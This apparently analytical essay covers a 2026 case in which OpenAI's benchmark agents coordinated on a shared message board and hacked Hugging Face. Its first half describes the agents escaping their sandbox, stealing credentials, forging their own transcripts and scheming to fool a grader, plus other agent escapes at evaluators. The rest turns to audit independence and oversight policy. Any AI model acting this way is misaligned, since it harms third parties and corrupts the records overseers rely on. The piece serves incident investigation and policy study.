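On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed a way to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would systematically log cases in which agents acted against people's intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, an investigation of the worst ones.

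### What an investigation has to settle

METR wants investigators to answer questions of roughly five kinds:

- What happened, and which models did it? This includes how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they worked together.
- Which safeguards were running, and why did they fail?
- Was the behaviour part of a pattern, and would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
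- How did the behaviour arise in training?
- Would the developer's planned fixes remove the cause?

The last two matter most for prevention. If a company closes the gap its agents used but keeps rewarding agents for finding gaps, the agents will probably find another.

They are also the hardest to answer. According to The Decoder, the access METR thinks investigators need includes complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and permission to run every model involved. An even more thorough investigation would remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was one of these narrower inquiries.

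### The attack and the terms of the inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. Roughly 700 of these later joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

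METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry, which METR and OpenAI agreed to on July 29. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days in its offices, but they spent six over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

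OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry would cover, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records came from the last week of that period. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
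6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question, but also the one most likely to shift attention from the models to the test. The investigators concluded that the benchmark had contributed to the incident. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into as instructed, and agents given an impossible task tend to look for ways to cheat.

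The agreement left out most of METR's other questions. The investigators were not to assess whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's response and planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR states that the published report notes every other removal that was important to the conclusions. One of these removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which readers would need to know to judge what caused the attack.

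### How more data changed the findings

On their first visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31, the investigators began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, but the copy arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators acknowledged that they could not draw confident conclusions.

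The investigators returned on August 5 and 6 to check how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three were in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and put the share in the transcripts at roughly 30%. The investigators had already written a much longer report, but their evidence lacked most of the activity behind the attack.

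The way OpenAI had selected the first transcripts made this worse. Its staff had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. A search like that finds agents during the attack but can easily miss the earlier work that led to it. For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI instead searched for every agent that had used the message board. That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators repeated their check with another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

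With the new data, the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They could also follow large joint projects from one agent to the next. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments, and not a stage of a project as they had thought. Cotra said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the team learned about the agents' complex organization only on its last day in the building. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, their published report would have missed the falsified records and most of this organization.

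The finished report also gives a different motive for the attack from the one in news reports, which had described the agents as trying to steal the answers to the test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. But they believed that an automated grader would read their records and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

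The motive affects the remedy. Hiding the answers more securely would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Threatening to inspect their records might have made matters worse, since they tampered with the records because they expected an inspection.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular actions on ethical grounds. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

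### Gaps, forgeries and unreliable analysts

Almost a tenth of the agents' activity on the message board was missing from the evidence, because some transcripts stopped early and technical resets had erased parts of others. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

The investigators found forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small and obvious experiments. They could not rule out more convincing ones, because a successful forgery would be hard to detect and their search had missed some cases they knew about. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by then they had enough control of the service to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.

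A larger problem was that there was too much evidence for anyone to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if the average was only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied on AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages. The team ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts but had little time to read the latest results from three of them.

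The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous".

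These analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR admits that its methods were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". The investigators noticed no lies but doubted they would have caught any. A model from another developer would at least not have been reading about its own copies, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its confidential records.

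The investigators also could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant the investigators could not test whether it would attack again in a similar situation, or whether changing one condition would stop it.

These weaknesses matter most for what the investigators did not find. The statement that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on the AI analysts having recognized nearly every attempt.

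### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. It covers a longer period than the independent inquiry did and describes several occasions on which staff or monitoring software noticed something wrong:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
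- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7. By the next day agents had reached the internet again.
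- On July 19 another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in three days earlier.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognize the message board's existence or significance in early July. But the responders of June 27 knew about the board, and OpenAI does not explain why their knowledge did not reach those leaders, or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) criticized OpenAI's report for its lack of self-reflection about decisions and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

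OpenAI is more forthcoming about the technical causes. It reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found that cheating and unauthorized probing of computer systems had increased during training that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had also risen sharply. The training process had sometimes rewarded the misconduct. For example, one agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing it gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

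This explanation is plausible and the most detailed one available, but retraining without the suspect data, as METR suggests, would isolate the cause better than observing an increase during training. OpenAI also reports that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% came from the 22% of the benchmark that no model had ever solved.

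The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. The reports also seem to differ on the forged records. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, but METR found forgeries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have been referring to other logs or to training runs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work, so nobody reconciled the two accounts.

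Hugging Face published a third account, based on evidence that OpenAI did not control. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that this account included lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's account had no code and did not disclose the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Hugging Face could show what the agents did in its systems, but not their reasoning or how OpenAI had trained them.

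For most of METR's questions, the public had only OpenAI's answers at the end of August.

| Question | METR and Redwood's inquiry | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and which models did it? | A detailed account of July 7 to 13 | April to late July, with less about the agents' reasoning |
| Why did the safeguards fail? | Out of scope | Technical causes, with little about staff decisions |
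| Was it part of a pattern? | Out of scope | Earlier episodes from the spring, but an "outlier scenario" overall |
| Would the agents have done worse? | Out of scope | Tests of whether ordinary product settings reduce the behaviour |
| How did it arise in training? | Out of scope | Increases in cheating, probing and serious unauthorized communication |
| Will the fixes work? | Out of scope | A plan, with preliminary tests by the company |

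The answer about whether the incident was part of a pattern soon looked doubtful. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That month OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. By the time California sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

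OpenAI's fixes are hard to judge from its own tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also would not have been enough, since staff had received one on June 27 and let the test continue. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this by expecting staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

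A later incident may have tested that rule. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its test environment on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is true, OpenAI had improved its detection more than its response.

### Who set the terms

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, one of the organizations that carried out the inquiry, made the strongest complaint about it. He told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He was more concerned about the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, most of which happened after July 13, outside the dates OpenAI chose for the inquiry. The agents involved on July 19 included copies of another internal model,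 from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, and these copies used material that earlier agents had left behind. An inquiry into that episode could have shown whether the problem was spreading from one model to the next.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, complained in a letter on September 9 that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had been "reckless" to continue testing. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that he sent the company 16 detailed questions. His complaint about redaction is hard to reconcile with METR's assurance, unless he meant the gaps that METR had marked. The restrictions on scope seem to have kept more from the public than the redactions did, because an investigator can mark where a company removed text but has no findings to report on questions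 that nobody was allowed to investigate.

METR justifies accepting these terms by arguing that the inquiry set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave outside investigators access while its own investigation was still under way, and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. When the investigators found that most of the evidence was missing, OpenAI checked their calculation and invited them back. The published findings were embarrassing to the company and appeared only four weeks after the agreement. OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the lessons to support future investigations.

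Without OpenAI's consent, the public would probably know much less about what the agents did and why, and a developer that saw a rival suffer for its openness might refuse access to the next investigators. METR acknowledges that this worry influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. But the next developer could also copy the limits on this investigation, letting outsiders study its agents in detail but not its own decisions. Future agreements would set a better precedent if they were as generous with records as OpenAI was and let the investigators choose the dates and questions.

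### The transport-accident model

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, propose a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes without letting airlines choose the questions. They explain that the NTSB can issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence), talk to employees and hire outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who examined the OpenAI incident did so with the company's consent.

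With a subpoena, an investigator could have obtained the records from May, when agents first used a message board, and from the days after July 13. The investigator could also have asked the staff on call on June 27 why they let the test continue. A duty to preserve evidence would have mattered too. When OpenAI replaced the shared service on July 6, the new version did not contain the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but METR's team saw only one transcript from before the replacement. The research model is the closest equivalent to the wreckage in a crash investigation, and an official investigator might have been able to order a supervised test of it.

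California's attorney general has already used a subpoena, but his lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to volunteer as little as possible. An agency whose main task was to explain incidents might get fuller answers, particularly about mistakes that broke no law.

Developers would worry about their secrets and about several agencies investigating them at once. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property. Arnold and Llerena would allow an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, confine it to the incident, protect certain confidential information by law and give one agency priority. But an investigator confined to the attack on Hugging Face might again have been unable to ask about the other 80 or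 so cases, so the agency would need permission to follow a cause from one incident to another.

Congress has not created such a body. In July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

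Legal powers would also not solve one of the inquiry's main problems, which was that it had too much evidence to read. The three investigators already had 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, and a subpoena for the whole period from April to late July would have added many more. A public investigator would need a large staff, or AI analysts considerably more trustworthy than the ones METR used.

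## Keeping auditors independent and competent

Full access to a developer's records is of little use if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. An auditor has such a reason when the developer chooses it, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract. It may lose the client if its report is severe, but a lenient report does it no harm unless something later goes wrong. The Illinois law forbids payment that depends on the result, but the auditor still has an interest in getting its contract renewed.

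Money can also influence an auditor less directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it that they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving from auditing to industry or from industry to auditing. They would also standardize contracts so that a company could not shop around for the most lenient terms.

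### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from pollution audits of factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits of heavily polluting plants by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

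In practice, many auditors seem to have skipped the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

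- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

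Late in the second year, the engineers made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, where a reading was unlikely to attract attention, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

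Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases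 where the excess was small. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected serious punishment.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if there were no surprise visits, and auditors known for leniency would still attract customers if plants chose their own auditors.

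Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but not the on-site rechecks. Four years later, officials were still checking only the audit reports, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). They gave no reason, though 3ie suggests they may have lacked staff or money, or been influenced by existing auditors. The 80% reduction is therefore not good evidence of how well the statewide system works.

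### What would work for AI

Regulators could assign AI auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, but the small number of auditors would be a problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a random draw would give the developer its preferred firm a third of the time. AI auditors also need months to learn a developer's systems, so a new draw every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients.

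Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking a chimney. A second team could repeat a hacking test if the developer had kept the same model and the first team had recorded its tools and budget, but it could not expect the same answers from a second interview with a nervous engineer.

Another way to test auditors is to change something secretly and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, and AI researchers already do something similar when they plant flaws in models. A regulator could give every auditor a doctored model, or a set of release records with one approval missing, and base bonuses or licences on what each one finds. Auditors might learn to recognize the planted cases, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new ones.

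Gujarat's auditors also had the advantage of a numerical limit, which most AI auditors lack. An auditor who reported 140 milligrams of particles when the true figure was 300 had filed a false report. An AI auditor who decides that a company's safeguards are "appropriate" can be just as lenient without falsifying anything. Independent auditors therefore need precise claims to check as well as protection from their clients.

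### Enron, the rating agencies and the PCAOB

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. A firm that audited an AI developer while also selling services built on the developer's models would face a similar temptation.

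Andersen's customers left after the scandal, which should frighten other auditors. But the policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms, because so few are left. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

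Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. Scholl explains that if an agency's employee doubted that a bundle deserved the top grade of AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government recognition did not make the agencies strict.

Incompetence doesn't fully explain the bad ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex loan bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so people inside the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

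Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The law also restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, but companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress declined to require it.

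Some evidence suggests that the inspections improved audits. Several foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so in a 2016 study the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed from the others in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide.

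Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Because there are so few frontier developers, such a body could recheck part of every audit. But it would have to recruit its experts from the same small group that auditors and developers hire from.

### Who should choose and pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose and pay the assessors. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. For each of the leading companies, that would have been between $10 million and $50 million in 2025. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, which offers moderate assurance, costs $1 million or more, so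 even the smallest of these contributions could pay for several audits a year.

The plan relies on companies to contribute voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. A developer that disliked its assessor could stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would need a law.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay for some of the damage if an auditor misses a danger. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the inspection organizations known as TÜV. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be global and systemic, which would make them much harder to insure. Insurers would also need clear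 liability laws, since they have little reason to prevent harm that nobody has to pay for.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The developer | The developer | Quick to arrange | A severe report may cost the auditor the next contract |
| Levy or common fund | An independent body | All developers, by a formula | No developer can dismiss its auditor | Developers may influence the fund, or leave if it is voluntary |
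| Public body | The government | Taxpayers | Can have legal powers and has no client to please | Political pressure and difficulty matching industry salaries |
| Insurer | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer loses money if the audit is wrong | Ignores harm that the policy does not cover |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | No fees from developers | Unpredictable money, and access depends on goodwill |
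| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a government list | The developer | Verifiers have a reason to invent cheaper methods | Verifiers may compete by being lenient |

The White House accord uses the first arrangement. For checking legal compliance, a compulsory levy with random assignment looks better because it comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Company contracts are still reasonable for advice for a developer's own use, as long as nobody presents it as an independent audit.

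### The case for licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that neither governments nor industry can write good AI rules alone. Legislators lack the technical knowledge. Industry standards bodies have it, but they are not accountable to the public for decisions about matters such as discrimination. The public often cannot read the standards, either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

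They would have the government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could then require access to the cars' data, build software to spot dangerous driving and, with government authorization, fine a company that broke its rules.

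Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investment in better ways of checking AI, which they think the public sector is unlikely to develop. The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, because each would have to achieve the outcomes the government set to keep its licence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

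Fathom, the nonprofit that supported the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act, promotes a voluntary version in which complying companies get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, a summary of an interview about the plan, predicts a "race to the top" in safety standards. California's SB 813 first proposed such a scheme, but under the final law an audit is only evidence for a court to weigh.

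### Scholl's objection and the possible replies

Scholl expects competition to lower verifiers' standards instead. A verifier that demands more than the government's minimum will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so developers will leave it. Customers may not object, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, and some might prefer a lightly checked model with more features. Scholl also argues that in Fathom's version, the only meaningful penalty a verifier can impose cuts off its own revenue.

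Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the verifiers and revoke the licences of those that fail. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, also accept that private governance cannot do everything governments can. Government oversight of verifiers is a good solution where failures are common enough to count, as with car accidents, but a much weaker one for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 1% under a strict verifier and 2% under a lenient one. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is then about 90% under the strict verifier and 82% under the lenient one. The government would probably see two clean records and have no reason to revoke either licence.

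Officials would therefore have to judge verifiers by their work as well as by outcomes, using surprise rechecks and planted flaws. Random assignment would also stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, but Scholl warns that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The Gujarat trial suggests a way to combine random assignment with competition. Auditors there could not compete for individual plants, but in the second year the more accurate ones earned more. An AI regulator could assign developers at random and give more work to verifiers that found more planted flaws. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate instead of lenient. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, and it depends on the regulator being able to plant realistic flaws.

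### Who may delete what

If a developer can remove an auditor's conclusions, the public may not see them, even when the auditor is honest. The terms governing such removals have varied even among METR's recent projects.

| Project | What the developer could block | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | OpenAI had this right, but METR changed no conclusions because of its review |
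| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | The companies' own non-public facts, but not the report as a whole | The companies approved which facts METR could disclose |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report | Publication of the whole review | Anthropic had a veto but removed nothing |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | Non-public information, except a general account of the terms | The report marks every removal that was important to the conclusions |

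When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would look only for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning was useful because an informal understanding is least reliable when the findings would most embarrass the developer. Even when an evaluator discloses such terms, readers cannot tell whether it softened a draft in advance to avoid a dispute.

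Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027. If its contract resembles the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, OpenAI could treat much of what Apollo learns as confidential. Readers of any report should look for a statement of who approved it and what they removed.

According to a column in the Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The columnist suggests letting companies correct errors and identify dangerous details, while an independent security expert decides what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement. This seems sensible, because a company that decided what to withhold could remove findings that were embarrassing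 but not dangerous.

### Too few evaluators

METR has six people working at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. If all six companies in the White House accord hosted a team of that size, they would need 36 specialists, not counting anyone who rechecks their work. METR has also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect conclusions about four developers. California's register of AI auditors, due to open in 2027, should give a partial count of the available firms, but registration will not prove that a firm can assess a frontier model.

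Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities, and would let several organizations combine their skills for one audit. For example, an accounting firm might examine who approved a release while a specialist laboratory tested the model. This would make better use of scarce experts, provided that one organization remained responsible for the overall conclusion.

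METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models. A theft in 2026 showed that this free use can be worth a great deal.

### When the evaluator is the weak point

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the control panel, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its API key, a password that lets software use a company's models, and received it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. METR (2026) explains that its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange errors, and that nobody was monitoring spending because METR wasn't billed for the credits.

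The key gave access only to public models. A key to a model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous, and evaluators need such keys for some of their most important tests. METR came closer to losing sensitive material in May, when attackers were probing its systems and a bug in its public website could have exposed unpublished data. Some of this data came from non-public models or included hidden reasoning, and staff had put it in the wrong database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and accessed no sensitive information in either incident.

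METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It told the affected developer when it discovered the theft, but told the public only on August 31. Before publishing, it showed the account to several AI companies and made minor wording changes in response, which it disclosed.

Evaluators can also lose control of the models they test. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases on August 4, both separate from the Hugging Face attack. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute asked agents to break into a simulated network and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. It named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The Institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the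 rest involved another developer's models. In one of Sol's two events, it used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside companies. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, although the setup did not work.

The Institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI says the Institute informed it six days later.

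The second case caused more damage. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, then found login details and used them. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected parties learned what had happened. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same test environment.

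OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and emergency stops. Developers have good reason to want these precautions, but they could also use them to justify excluding an evaluator who criticizes them. An accreditation body could instead set the security requirements, check that evaluators meet them and require evaluators to report their own incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but does not require evaluators to report failures in their own test environments.

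## Checking an international limit on AI training

Rival governments would need stronger evidence from one another than a regulator needs from a company, because a government controls its own courts, data centres and secret services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on hiding it. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4, their highest assurance level, for this kind of opponent.

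A hypothetical treaty could require countries to give notice before any training run above 10^26 operations. This rule would be mild, since a country could train a model of any size if it told the others first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stricter draft treaty, under which countries would report runs above one threshold before starting them and would never carry out runs above a second, higher threshold.

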